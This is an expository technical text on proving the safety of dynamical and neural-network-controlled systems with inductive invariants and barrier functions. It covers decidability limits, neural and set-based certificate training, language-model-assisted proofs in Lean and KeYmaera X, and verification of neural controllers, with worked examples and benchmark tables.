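The result also explains why examples like the parabola are unavoidable. Safety is also undecidable for systems that move in steps, with a different linear formula in each region. Suppose a computer could list and check the formulas in some family, and every safe system of this kind had an invariant in that family. We could then try the formulas one by one while also looking for crashes within one step, two steps and so on. One search would eventually succeed, so safety would be decidable. Therefore, for every such family, some safe systems have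 no invariant in it. Monniaux describes the opposite case, in which the formulas can express the reachable states of every program. Every safe program then has an invariant in the family, but no algorithm can check every candidate.

### Linear systems and two old problems

For systems that update their state with a single linear formula, nobody knows whether safety is decidable. In a linear recurrence sequence, such as the Fibonacci sequence, each term is a fixed linear combination of the few before it. The Skolem Problem is to decide whether a given integer sequence of this kind ever reaches zero, and the Positivity Problem is to decide whether all its terms are at least zero. Both are safety questions in which the state consists of the last few terms, each step computes the next term, and the unsafe states are those containing a zero (for Skolem) or a negative number (for Positivity).

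Some sequences have a simple invariant that proves they never reach zero. Suppose the first two terms are 1 and 1, and each later term is twice the previous one minus three times the one before that. The sequence continues with −1, −5, −7, 1, 23, 43, 17 and −95. It keeps changing sign, but no term is zero, because the first two terms are odd and the term after two consecutive odd terms is always odd.

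The general Skolem Problem has been unsolved for almost 90 years, and *Positivity Proofs for Third-Order Holonomic Sequences via Differences Scaled by Rational Functions* (2026) still described it as open in November 2026. Algorithms exist for sequences in which each term depends on at most four preceding ones. An algorithm for the Positivity Problem would also solve the Skolem Problem, so no general algorithm is known for Positivity either, but it is decidable when each term depends on at most five preceding ones.

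*Conjectural Decidability of the Skolem Problem* (Luca, Ouaknine and Worrell, 2026) proves that the Skolem Problem is decidable if a strengthened form of Cramér's conjecture about prime numbers is true. Cramér's conjecture limits the gap after a prime p to roughly (log p)², which is about 1,700 for primes near 10¹⁸. Even the Riemann hypothesis implies only a limit of the order of √p · log p, or about 40 billion for the same primes. *Twisted Rational Zeros and Local-Global Principles for Linear Recurrence Sequences* (2026) states that the resulting algorithm would be of no practical use.

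These problems reappear when a linear system has a controller. Fijalkow, Ouaknine and colleagues (2018), in *On the Decidability of Reachability in Linear Time-Invariant Systems*, consider systems in which each step multiplies the state by a matrix and adds an action. They ask whether some sequence of actions leads from a given state to a given target. The answer depends on the set of available actions:

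| Available actions | Can some sequence reach the target? |
|---|---|
| A point, line, plane or higher-dimensional equivalent | decidable in polynomial time |
| A bounded polyhedron, such as an interval | at least as hard as the Positivity Problem |
| A line, plane or equivalent, plus the option of doing nothing | at least as hard as the Skolem Problem |
| A finite union of lines, planes or equivalents | undecidable |

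Real actuators have limits, so the second row is the most relevant for controllers. In continuous time, the problem is about as hard as the Skolem Problem even with a single action between −1 and 1, according to *On the Decidability of Reachability in Continuous Time Linear Time-Invariant Systems* (2020).

Fijalkow and colleagues also found a decidable case with bounded actions. The system must start at the origin, its motion must die out without input, the actions must be able to push it in every direction, and some power of its matrix must have only real eigenvalues. The car does not qualify, because it keeps its speed if it neither brakes nor accelerates. The hard part of the proof concerns targets on the edge of the reachable set.

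If no sequence of actions can reach an unsafe target, every controller avoids it and a shield is unnecessary. Most machines can crash if steered badly, so a designer usually only needs to know whether a particular controller is safe.

### What a failed search means

A search for an invariant can miss one that is easy to state. Monniaux gives the example of proving that a counter stays below 1,000 when it starts at 0, sometimes goes up by 1, and returns to 0 when it exceeds 42. A standard analysis computes the ranges 0 to 0, 0 to 1, 0 to 2 and so on, then extrapolates to all numbers from 0 upwards. The usual refinement afterwards does not narrow this range enough to prove the bound, even though the range from 0 to 42 is an inductive invariant. The analysis succeeds immediately if it is given less precise information, namely that the counter starts somewhere between 0 and 42. With some other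 tools, renaming a variable can determine whether they find an invariant or run out of time.

A tool that looks for an invariant should therefore have three possible results. It can report "safe" if it finds an invariant and "unsafe" if it finds a run that reaches an unsafe state. Otherwise it has to report "unknown", which with a time limit can happen for any of the reasons above. More time, a different template or a search for crashes may produce a definite answer, but there is no general rule for how long to wait.

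A tool can succeed on most of the systems people give it even though safety is undecidable. Taheri and colleagues' best configuration found valid barrier functions for 90 of 100 benchmark systems. For the other ten, it could return only the candidate that met the most conditions, which does not prove the system safe or unsafe.

Restricting the class of systems or the size of the invariant can also make a question decidable. *Deciding Reachability for 3-Dimensional Multi-Linear Systems* (Tveretina and Funke, 2011) identifies three-dimensional systems with piecewise-constant velocity for which an exact algorithm can decide reachability. In experiments, the algorithm could be orders of magnitude more efficient than simulation. *Regular Model Checking Upside-Down* (Esparza, Raskin and Welzel-Mohr) studies discrete systems of unlimited size, such as any number of philosophers sharing forks around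 a table. Safety is undecidable for these systems, but for any fixed limit on the number of clauses in an invariant, an algorithm can decide whether such invariants are enough to prove safety. A single clause was enough for many of the benchmarks.

The theorems also cover arbitrary systems, but a designer can choose a controller that is easy to verify. An earlier example required a polynomial of degree at least 98, because the car began to brake at a fixed distance and was safe only from certain starting distances. A controller that brakes fully whenever keeping the car's speed would leave too little room to stop has an inductive invariant of degree 2, v² ≤ 16d.

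## Invariants proposed by neural networks and language models

The inequality v² ≤ 16d satisfies the three conditions for the braking car whether it comes from a physics textbook, a template search or a lucky guess. An unreliable source, such as a neural network or a language model, can therefore propose invariants too. A wrong proposal wastes only the time it takes to refute it, as long as nobody relies on a proposal before proving it for all states.

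Tests on many states can't replace that proof. Suppose a program proposes v² ≤ 16.1d. This set contains all the car's initial states and no unsafe state, and full braking keeps the car inside the set from almost every state in it. The exceptions form a strip along the edge of the set, about 10 cm wide at 20 m/s. A car in this strip, moving at 20 m/s and 24.9 m from the obstacle, needs 25 m to stop. It leaves the set after one second and hits the obstacle in the third. If a tester checks 5,000 random states with distances up to 200 m and speeds up to 20 m/s, there is a 36% chance that none of them lies in the strip.

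### Training a network on sampled states

Each layer of a neural network forms weighted sums of the previous layer's values and applies a function to each sum, such as tanh or ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero). A neural barrier function is a network that takes the state's components as inputs and outputs a single number, E. A network with more neurons can describe more complicated sets, and neither the set nor the system's equations have to be polynomial.

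Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, calls the combination of such a network with a check over all states a neural proof. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Train the network on sampled states until it meets the barrier conditions there.
2. Bound the network's values and slopes over whole regions of states, and compare the bounds with the conditions.
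3. Split any region where the bounds are inconclusive, and repeat step 2 on the parts.
4. If a region contains a counterexample, add it to the samples and return to step 1.

Training needs a loss, a number that measures how badly the network violates the conditions. In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025), Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues train control barrier functions, so their third condition requires only that some available action achieves Ė ≤ −E. Their loss adds up penalties for safe samples where E is too high, unsafe samples where E is too low, and samples where no available action meets the third condition. The first training phase only teaches the network to separate safe states from unsafe ones, and the second gradually adds the penalty for the third condition. The worst unsafe samples get extra weight in both phases.

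The penalty on safe samples pushes the network towards a large invariant, but it conflicts with the other penalties when some safe-looking states inevitably lead to a crash, because no invariant can contain those states. Vertovec and colleagues describe the training as somewhat heuristic. A low loss on the samples also doesn't prove anything about the states between them.

### Bounding a network over a region

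To see how the second step works, take a network with one input x and two neurons,

E = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 1.5,

and let the initial states run from −1 to 1. In this range E equals |x| − 1.5, so it never exceeds −0.5. The simplest verification method, interval arithmetic, bounds each neuron separately. Either neuron can output anything from 0 to 1, so the method concludes only that E is at most 0.5, which doesn't prove E ≤ 0. Splitting the range at x = 0 helps, because one of the neurons is then zero in each half, and the bound drops to −0.5.

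Linear bound propagation gets the same result without a split. It carries linear functions of the input from layer to layer instead of plain numbers. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. These bounds add up to 1, so E is at most −0.5. This works because the linear bounds keep the information that both neurons depend on the same x, which interval arithmetic loses.

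The condition on Ė is harder to check because it involves the network's slopes. By the chain rule, the slopes are products of terms from the different layers, and Ė multiplies them by the system's rates of change. A product of two varying quantities isn't linear, but it has linear bounds. If p is at least p₀ and q is at least q₀, then (p − p₀)(q − q₀) ≥ 0, and therefore

pq ≥ p₀q + q₀p − p₀q₀.

Vertovec and colleagues apply such bounds layer by layer. They approximate the system's equations with a first-order Taylor expansion whose error has a proven bound. The whole condition then becomes a linear inequality on each region.

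Their regions are simplices, which are triangles in two dimensions and tetrahedra in three. A linear function on a simplex takes its largest and smallest values at the corners, so checking the corners is enough. If the bounds neither prove nor refute the condition, the algorithm cuts the simplex in half across its longest edge. It makes most of these cuts where E is close to zero or where the third condition barely holds.

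The method verified every network in six benchmarks, including a cart balancing a pole, which has four state components. It took 1.7 seconds on a network with two layers of 64 neurons, while dReal, a general-purpose solver, took over ten minutes. On a network with layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons, the method finished in under two and a half minutes, while dReal timed out. The slowest run took 36 minutes and examined about three million regions. The tests ran on a desktop computer with a modest graphics card, which can process many regions at once.

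The bounds can also prove that a network violates a condition, and so supply counterexamples for the fourth step. Retraining is not guaranteed to succeed, because the new weights change E everywhere and fixing one region can break another that had already passed verification.

### Training until the loss is a proof

Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, remove the separate verification step. During training, they send whole sets of states through the network instead of individual samples, and they compute the loss from bounds on the results:

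loss = max(0, ε − L) + max(0, M) + Σ max(0, Dᵢ + ε).

Here L is a lower bound on E over the unsafe set, and M is an upper bound on E over the initial set. The numbers Dᵢ are upper bounds on Ė over small regions that together cover all states with E = 0, and ε is a small positive number. If the loss is zero, then E is positive in every unsafe state, at most zero in every initial state, and falling wherever E = 0. E therefore satisfies the strict boundary condition for barrier functions, and the system is safe.

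The set of states where E = 0 changes whenever the weights change, so the algorithm has to find it again in every training round. It does this by repeatedly splitting the state space and discarding the parts where the bounds rule out E = 0.

This kind of training also favours networks that are easy to verify. With interval arithmetic, the two-neuron network above would have a loss of 0.5 on the initial states, although its values there are all negative. Training would keep changing the weights until the upper bound was no longer positive. Kranzlmüller and colleagues use tighter sets than intervals, but their loss still penalises loose bounds as well as real violations.

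### Systems with thousands of state components

The number of regions needed to cover a state space usually grows rapidly with its dimension, as it did with the grids for controlled invariants. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) avoids this growth for monotone systems, in which raising any component of the state, or any input, never lowers a component of the next state. Road traffic is monotone if more cars on one stretch never lead to fewer cars on another.

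The fully braking car is monotone too, if we describe it by its speed and closeness to the obstacle. If one braking car is both closer and faster than another, it will still be at least as close and as fast a second later. Therefore, in any rectangular cell of states, the closest and fastest corner is the most dangerous and the opposite corner is the least dangerous.

Two calculations are then enough to check a cell, provided that E also increases as distance falls and speed rises. If E is positive at the least dangerous corner, no state in the cell belongs to the set, so the cell needs no further check. Otherwise it is enough that E ≤ 0 one step after the most dangerous corner, because E is no higher one step after any other state in the cell. For example, let E be v² − 16d and let the cell cover distances from 40 to 45 m and speeds from 16 to 20 m/s. The most dangerous corner, (40, 20),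 leads to (24, 12), where E is −240, so the whole cell passes.

The test can also reject a correct invariant. In the cell from 20 to 25 m at the same speeds, the corner (25, 16) is in the set, but (20, 20) is not, and it leads to (4, 12), where E is 80. Smaller cells don't help with this E, because full braking leaves E unchanged and every cell that the boundary crosses therefore fails. To pass, a candidate needs some slack at its boundary or a boundary that follows the edges of the cells.

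An unsafe set is ordered if any state at least as high in every component as an unsafe state is itself unsafe. Alavi and colleagues prove that if the unsafe set is also ordered, a system of this kind is safe if and only if it has an increasing barrier function. Restricting E to increasing functions therefore does not exclude any safe system. They represent these functions with networks that combine non-negative weights with maxima and minima, because non-negative weights and ReLU alone would produce only convex functions.

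The method needs a simulator but not the system's equations. These are average results over ten runs:

| System | State components | Simulator queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ribosome flow model | 500 | 8,001 | 62 min |
| Motorway traffic | 1,000 | 151,001 | 9 min |
| Fully connected oscillators | 9,000 | 9,007 | 7 min |
| Oscillators linked like a power grid | 13,659 | 13,666 | 13 min |

Two earlier methods failed on all four, either running out of memory or not finishing within 12 hours. The traffic proof uses k-induction with k = 50,000, so it spans many steps.

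Such large systems can be verified because a monotone system can have a very simple invariant. Suppose that every component has an upper limit, and that the state with every component at its limit leads to a state within the limits, even with the highest possible inputs. Then a system that starts within the limits stays within them, and a single query is enough to prove this, however many components there are. The number of queries grows only linearly with the dimension if, as Alavi and colleagues assume in their proof, the number of cells doesn't grow with it.

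The user also has to know that the system is monotone, since finitely many queries can't establish this. A predator–prey system, for example, is not monotone, because more predators lead to fewer prey. Alavi and colleagues point out that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, but analyzing the larger system may fail to prove safety even if the original is safe.

### What counts as verified

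Papers on barrier functions use the word "verified" for results of very different strength.

| Method | What success establishes | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The conditions hold at the sampled states | Violations between the samples |
| Sum of squares with rounded numbers | The conditions hold up to small errors | Rounding can hide a violation |
| Solver with a tolerance | No counterexample exists, if the answer is "unsatisfiable" | The other answer is inconclusive |
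| Exact solver | No counterexample exists | A bug in a large program |
| Proof in Lean | The conditions follow from standard axioms | A bug in Lean's small core, or a wrong statement of the problem |

Rounding matters most when a condition only just holds. The polynomial x² − 2x + 1 is never negative, because it equals (x − 1)². If a solver returns 0.99999999 as the last coefficient, the polynomial is slightly negative at x = 1. Rounding can also make the bounds that neural verifiers calculate wrong, unless the software rounds every bound in the safe direction.

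Solvers for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) search for a counterexample, such as a state with E = 0 and Ė ≥ 0. If the solver returns "unsatisfiable", no such state exists and the condition is proved. Exact answers are difficult with many non-polynomial functions, so dReal solves a slightly relaxed problem. If the relaxed problem has no solution, neither does the original, and the condition is still proved. If the relaxed problem has a solution, dReal returns "δ-sat", and the original may or may not have a solution.

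The braking car shows why a true condition can produce a δ-sat answer. Under full braking, Ė is exactly zero, so no state has Ė > 0. With a tolerance of 0.001, the relaxed test is Ė > −0.001, which every state passes. A smaller positive tolerance would not change the answer.

Some tools nevertheless accept δ-sat as a success, or leave out a small region where the conditions are hard to prove. To measure the effect of such allowances, Cao and colleagues ran five earlier methods on 51 systems that at least one of the methods could handle. Together the methods verified 19 systems under their own conditions, but only 11 of these results passed a strict check. Of the other eight, four relied only on a δ-sat answer, and four were polynomial certificates that failed an independent recheck. These counts include proofs of stability as well as safety. A system whose certificate failed the recheck is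 unproven but may still be safe.

### BarrierBench

Language models can propose barrier functions as ordinary formulas, which are easier to check than neural networks. Taheri and colleagues tested this on BarrierBench, a set of 100 systems with one to eight state components. For 68 of them, the model also had to supply a controller. With a single prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 41 systems and ChatGPT-4o solved 17.

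In the full framework, a model first looks for a similar system in a database of solved problems and uses that system's barrier function as an example. It then proposes a formula for the new system. The framework tests the formula at 5,000 sampled states and rejects it if any condition fails. Formulas that pass go to an SMT solver. After a failure, the model receives information about which condition failed and where. It first adjusts the coefficients, then the formula's structure, and eventually starts again with a different form. With this framework, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 90 systems and ChatGPT-4o solved 46.

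Part of the improvement may come from more attempts, because the framework can try up to 25 formulas per system. On its first attempt, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 49 systems, eight more than with the single prompt, so most of the gain came from later attempts. The comparison doesn't show how many of those later attempts would have succeeded without the feedback.

Some of the systems are also easy. In one, each step brings the state a hundred times closer to the origin, so a disc around the origin is an obvious invariant. In another, a pendulum-like system with four state components, the controller can push each component directly and with unlimited force. The model's controller pulls every component towards zero, which few real machines would allow. Cao and colleagues kept only 32 of the 100 systems for their own benchmark. They dropped 54 because the controller cancelled the difficult terms or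 because the extra components had little effect, and they kept none of the nine systems with five or more components.

When a solver can't handle a function such as a sine, the framework may replace the function with a Taylor approximation, so the solver's result may not hold for the original system. Suppose a point moves along a line at the rate sin x − 0.8, and the candidate invariant is x ≤ 2. Replacing sin x with x − x³/6 gives a rate of −0.13 at x = 2, so the point appears to move back into the set. The true rate is +0.11, so the point leaves the set. A Taylor approximation is safe to use only with a bound on its error, such as the one Vertovec and colleagues include.

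### LLM2Cert

LLM2Cert, which Cao and colleagues presented in October 2026, keeps the original conditions and uses Lean for the hard ones. A language model (here a version of GPT-5.6) proposes a barrier function and, if necessary, a controller. The software turns the proposal into one proof obligation per condition and tests the obligations on samples. SMT solvers then try to prove each obligation that suits them, with a limit of 30 seconds per obligation. The language model writes Lean proofs for the rest.

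The software fixes the statement beforehand and lets the model write only the proof, so the model cannot succeed by proving something weaker. The software also rejects proofs that add axioms or contain "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing step.

The earlier example with the unit disc as its invariant shows how this works. Its two state components, x and y, change at the rates

ẋ = y + u, ẏ = −0.3x − 0.2(1 + cos x)y − 0.1x³ + w.

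The actions u and w must lie between −1 and 1. The initial states form a disc of radius 0.6 around the origin, and the unsafe states form a disc of radius 1 around (2, 2). The language model proposed

E = x² + y² − 1, u = −x/(1 + x²), w = −y/(1 + y²).

This leads to four obligations:

- The actions stay within their limits. This is true because x/(1 + x²) always lies between −½ and ½.
- E ≤ 0 in every initial state. There, x² + y² is at most 0.36, so E is at most −0.64.
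- E > 0 in every unsafe state. The nearest one is about 1.83 from the origin, so E is at least 2.3.
- Ė < 0 wherever E = 0.

The solvers cvc5 and Z3 proved the first three. For the fourth, the rate of change is

Ė = (1.4 − 0.2x²)xy − 0.4(1 + cos x)y² − 2x²/(1 + x²) − 2y²/(1 + y²).

The earlier bound of −0.3 on the unit circle holds because xy is at most ½ there, cosine is at least −1, and both denominators are at most 2.

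This argument is short, but the cosine prevented every solver from proving the condition. Z3 and Yices don't support cosine, dReal requires bounds on x and y, which this problem lacks, and cvc5 ran out of time. The language model's first proof in Lean cited a theorem under the wrong name, and its second applied a theorem incorrectly. Lean accepted the third. A user could also have replaced cos x in the condition with a new variable between −1 and 1, since the argument uses only those bounds.

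The benchmark for LLM2Cert has 105 problems, 54 about safety and the rest about stability or related properties. LLM2Cert solved 81 of them, including 45 of the safety problems. Of the 51 systems that the earlier methods could handle, it solved 40 under the strict conditions, while those methods solved 11. Under their own conditions, the earlier methods also solved two systems that LLM2Cert did not.

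The 81 solutions contained 296 proof obligations. Solvers proved 253 of them and Lean the remaining 43. Cao and colleagues also gave all 296 to each kind of tool separately, with 15 minutes per obligation:

| | Polynomial systems (41) | Other systems (40) | Average time per solved system |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMT solvers only | 41 | 18 | 4 s |
| Lean only | 30 | 34 | about 10 min |

The solvers verified 58 of the 81 systems with 30 seconds per obligation and only one more with the full 15 minutes, so more time would hardly have helped. Lean is slower because the language model often needs several attempts. The model repaired more failed proofs when it received more detailed feedback. Of 26 first proofs that failed, it repaired one when told only that the proof had failed, 17 when shown Lean's error messages, and 21 when the software also sorted the errors and suggested existing theorems.

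LLM2Cert did less well on larger systems, solving 8 of 14 new problems with five to ten state components and strongly interacting parts. In ten of its 24 failures overall, time ran out while the model was working on a Lean proof, and in six the software never received a usable formula.

### A language model steering KeYmaera X

Proofs in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software with continuous motion, usually need an expert to choose which rules to apply and when. Kabra and colleagues gave this task to GPT-5. The model writes a proof script and KeYmaera X runs it. If the proof fails, the model summarises the lessons so far and then tries again.

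The five test problems, chosen to be difficult, were a predator–prey system, a train with air brakes, a chemical reaction, the cooling system of a nuclear power plant, and an oscillator. KeYmaera X's own automation solved none of them, but with GPT-5 KeYmaera X solved all five within a limit of eight runs and $24 per problem. Giving GPT-5 a full list of its earlier attempts instead of a summary reduced the number solved to two. GPT-5 found a proof for the cooling system in less than an hour, for about $7, whereas a human expert had needed three days.

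The predator–prey proof depends on an inductive invariant. Prey x and predators y change at the rates

ẋ = ax − bxy, ẏ = cxy − gy,

where a, b, c and g are positive constants. The forest department from the earlier example adds animals at unpredictable intervals to keep both populations above given minimums, but it can't remove any. Both rates are zero when there are g/c prey and a/b predators. The invariant consists of the states where

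- the prey number at least their minimum and at most g/c, and
- the predators number at least their minimum and at most a/b.

For example, let a = 1, b = 0.05, c = 0.01 and g = 0.5, with minimums of 30 prey and 10 predators. The populations balance at 50 prey and 20 predators, so the invariant is the rectangle from 30 to 50 prey and 10 to 20 predators. If there are 40 prey and 12 predators, the department adds 10 prey and 8 predators. The populations then stay at the balance point, which is a corner of the rectangle, until the next opportunity.

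The upper limits are there because the department can add animals but not remove them, so above those limits it could no longer reach the balance point. The invariant therefore leaves out some harmless states. For example, from 60 prey and 20 predators, the populations would cycle without any help, with the prey between about 41 and 60 and the predators between about 17 and 23, so neither would fall to its minimum.

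GPT-5 found this invariant and the numbers of animals to add, and wrote a 49-line proof script. The proof holds for all positive values of the four constants, provided the balance point is not below the minimums. The work took two sets of four parallel runs, lasted about two hours in total and cost nearly $16. Some lines of the script prove that 1 = 1 to work around a bug that kept KeYmaera X from applying a valid rule. KeYmaera X checks every use of a rule and passes the remaining arithmetic to Z3, so the result relies on both programs.

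In a harder version of the task, Kabra and colleagues removed some of the starting assumptions and asked for a complete description of the safe actions. The model had to find the states from which the system could be kept safe, and how to keep it safe. It solved four of the five problems on a budget of $10 per problem.

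## Proving invariants for neural network controllers

A shield leaves a neural network controller unverified and checks its actions one at a time while the system runs. The alternative is to prove in advance that the network f never chooses an action that leaves the invariant I. With A(s) as the safe action set in state s, the condition is

f(s) ∈ A(s) for every state s in I.

If this holds, every step the network takes from a state in I ends in I. If I also contains the initial states and no unsafe state, it is an inductive invariant of the closed loop, and the system needs no shield or fallback controller.

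For a very small network, we can prove the condition by hand. Suppose the car's controller has two neurons:

a = ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 8) − 8, with z = 0.4d − 0.5v.

The car brakes fully if z ≤ 0, keeps its speed if z ≥ 8, and brakes partially in between. Let I be the set of states with v² ≤ 16d and v ≤ 20. We saw earlier that an acceleration a uses up (1 + a/8) × (distance covered) of the spare distance m = d − v²/16. In I, z is at most 0.4m, so 1 + a/8 is at most 0.05m. The car never accelerates, so it covers at most 20 meters in a second and uses up at most 0.05m × 20 = m. It never uses up more spare distance than it has, so I is closed.

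A small change to the network can break this proof. If the first 8 is changed to 10, the car accelerates at +2 m/s² wherever z ≥ 10. At 50 m and 20 m/s, z is exactly 10, so the car accelerates and ends up at 29 m and 22 m/s, where it can no longer stop.

Larger networks offer no such shortcut, for several reasons:

- Each ReLU neuron either outputs zero or passes its input on. A network with 100 of them can have up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, about 10³⁰, each with its own linear formula.
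- The condition combines the network with the system's dynamics. Specialised network verifiers typically accept only linear conditions, and the stopping distance is quadratic. General-purpose solvers accept both parts but struggle with the network's size.
- The claim covers a continuum of states, so testing them individually can't prove it.

### Reachable sets over a fixed number of steps

Many tools verify neural controllers without invariants. They start with the initial states and compute a set containing every state the system can be in after one step, then after two, and so on up to a fixed horizon. If none of these sets overlaps the unsafe set, the system is safe up to the horizon, but this doesn't prove that it stays safe afterward.

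Errors also accumulate, because the tool computes each set from the previous one. Suppose the states rotate around the origin by 45° per step and the tool describes every set as an upright box. After one step, a square with sides of length 1 is tilted by 45°, and the smallest upright box around it has sides of length √2. The next step rotates this larger box, so the width grows by a factor of √2 again. After eight steps, the real square is back where it started, but the computed box is 16 times as wide.

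Checking an invariant involves only one step, always from the same set, so errors can't build up in this way. Reachable sets can still lead to a proof for unlimited time if a newly computed set lies within the earlier ones, since no step can then leave their union, but the growing errors make this less likely.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, give an idea of the current scale of these methods. Their tool, CLIPPER, computes bounds for the network and the dynamics together. If the bounds are too loose, it splits a set of states or treats a neuron's two cases separately. They tested it on 12 problems from a 2025 competition, with the motion approximated by Euler steps. Eight of the systems meet their specifications, and CLIPPER certified six of these. Here are some of the eight:

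| Problem | State components | Steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | certified in 0.5 s |
| Aircraft attitude | 6 | 30 | certified in 3.5 s |
| Simple car model | 4 | 50 | certified in 79 s |
| Navigation | 4 | 30 | certified in 14 min |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | inconclusive |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | inconclusive |

None of the five other tools in the comparison solved the last two problems either. CLIPPER represents its sets as axis-aligned boxes. Its developers think this is why an older tool with more flexible shapes was faster on the car and navigation problems, where the sets rotate.

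To limit the errors, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, compute sets forward from the initial states and backward from the unsafe ones. If the forward sets avoid the unsafe states and the last forward set overlaps none of the backward sets, the system is safe for the combined number of steps, but the guarantee doesn't extend beyond them. Backward steps take more computation, so for a car model with a horizon of 50 steps, they use 47 forward steps and 3 backward ones.

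### A condition between the network and the environment

Zhou and Tripakis (2023), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, keep the invariant and split the proof in two. They insert an intermediate condition on states and actions, which they call a bridge, and prove that

- for every state s in I, the bridge holds for s and the network's action f(s), and
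- whenever the bridge holds for a state and an action, all successors lie in I.

The first claim concerns only the network, so a network verifier can prove it. The second concerns only the environment, and a general-purpose solver can prove it. Together they imply that I is closed.

The bridge usually has to involve the state as well as the action. In an example from the paper, a counter should go from 0 to 3 and then return to 0. The network outputs −1 to count up and 1 to reset. A bridge that only requires the output to be −1 or 1 would allow an output of −1 when the counter is at 3, which takes it to 4. The bridge must restrict the output to −1 when the counter is between 0 and 2, and to 1 when it is at 3.

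Zhou and Tripakis's algorithm constructs the bridge automatically. It starts with I as a single piece. The network verifier computes bounds on the network's actions over the piece, and the solver checks whether every action within these bounds keeps every state of the piece in I. If so, the piece and its bounds become part of the bridge. If every such action takes every such state out of I, the algorithm reports that I is not inductive. Otherwise, it halves the piece along each dimension and repeats the check on each part.

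The two-neuron network shows why splitting helps. In the region from 40 to 45 m and 16 to 20 m/s, its accelerations range from −2 to 0. The check fails because an acceleration of 0 is unsafe at 40 m and 20 m/s, even though the network brakes at −2 in that state. After four rounds of halving, the piece in this corner spans about 30 cm and 0.25 m/s. The network's accelerations there range from −2 to −1.75, all of which are safe.

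However, the splitting may never end. At 25 m and 20 m/s only full braking is safe, and the network brakes fully there. But every box around this state also contains states where the network brakes slightly less, so the bounds always include an action that would be unsafe in this state. The algorithm would split forever, even though I is inductive. A network is easier to verify if its actions stay some distance inside the limits of the safe action set.

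Zhou and Tripakis tested the algorithm on controllers that steer a point through a simple two-dimensional maze. The candidate invariant was a rectangle slightly smaller than the safe region. They compared the algorithm with giving the whole condition to the solver Z3 at once:

| Neurons in each of two layers | Whole condition at once | Split proof |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 52 s | 0.7 s |
| 56 | 20 min | 0.4 s |
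| 64 | over 1 hour | 0.8 s |
| 128 | over 1 hour | 2.2 s (not inductive) |
| 1,024 | over 1 hour | 1.9 s |

In a second version of the maze, an unknown factor between 0.5 and 1 scaled each movement. The algorithm verified all nine controllers for this version, taking at most 5.2 seconds.

They also ran two reachability tools, NNV and JuliaReach, on the first version for 50 steps. On three controllers, at least one tool failed because its sets grew too large, but the rectangle was an invariant for all three. Both tools proved the 128-neuron controller safe for 50 steps, although the rectangle is not inductive for it. That controller may be safe forever, but proving that would require a different invariant.

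The maze has only two state components, so each split creates four pieces. With six components, a split would create 64.

### Proving the safe actions first

VerSAILLE, a method by Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, deals with the environment before it looks at any network:

1. A designer writes down which actions a controller may take in each state. This description is called a control envelope. In the theorem prover KeYmaera X, the designer proves with an inductive invariant that any controller within the envelope keeps the system safe forever.
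2. A program turns the envelope into a formula that is true for exactly the permitted combinations of state and action.
3. A network verifier searches the invariant for a state in which the network's action makes the formula false. If there is none, the safety proof also applies to the network.

Only the first step involves the system's motion, so the designer doesn't have to repeat that proof for a new network. Like the KeYmaera X proofs described earlier, this proof can cover the time between decisions.

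Existing network verifiers could not carry out the third step because the formulas are usually nonlinear. Teuber and colleagues developed Mosaic, which encloses curved boundaries between straight lines and divides the search into linear problems. This approximation can produce false counterexamples, but a ReLU network is linear in a small region around each one, so an exact solver can check whether the region contains a real counterexample. For polynomial formulas and ReLU networks, Mosaic therefore always gives a correct answer given enough time.

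Teuber and colleagues' first case study is a car approaching another car that drives at constant speed. The invariant is v² ≤ 2Bd, where B is the strongest braking. For B = 8, this is the familiar v² ≤ 16d. The verifier took 87 seconds to show that a network with four layers of 64 neurons was unsafe. The network chose unsafe actions in about 3% of the states. They then trained the network further, starting about 13% of the training runs in the regions the verifier had found. After two rounds, the only unsafe actions left were at very small distances and low relative speeds, where an emergency brake could take over. Checking the new network took about two minutes. Six general-purpose solvers could not decide whether either network was safe, because they ran out of time or memory or returned "unknown".

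The largest case study is a collision avoidance system for aircraft, which advises pilots to climb or descend. It uses a separate network, with six layers of 45 neurons, for each previous piece of advice. Teuber and colleagues took the envelope and the invariant from an earlier proof by Jeannin and colleagues. They assumed that the other aircraft flies level, and checked heights up to 8,000 feet above or below it and times from 6 to 40 seconds before the aircraft meet.

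| Previous advice | Verdict | Total time | First counterexample after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | 21 min | – |
| Do not descend | safe | 17 min | – |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5.5 h | 2 min |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5.2 h | 5 min |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.1 h | 58 min |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.9 h | 22 min |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 3.7 h | 83 min |
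| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.5 h | 32 min |

In one counterexample, the system tells the pilot to climb and then reverses its advice, which leads to a near-collision six seconds later. The total times are long because they include listing every unsafe region, up to 49,428 for a single network. Because of how Mosaic divides the search, it needed about 19,000 linear questions for one network, while a simpler method could have produced up to 39 trillion.

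The two "safe" verdicts do not cover the advice "clear of conflict", and both networks have counterexamples if the other aircraft is climbing or descending. The verdict for "do not climb" also depended on the exact solver, because the linear approximation alone produced false counterexamples.

A third network steered an airship around obstacles in gusty wind. It flew 30,000 simulated steps without a crash, but the verifier found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the state space. These actions cause a crash only after particular sequences of gusts, which were extremely rare in the simulation.

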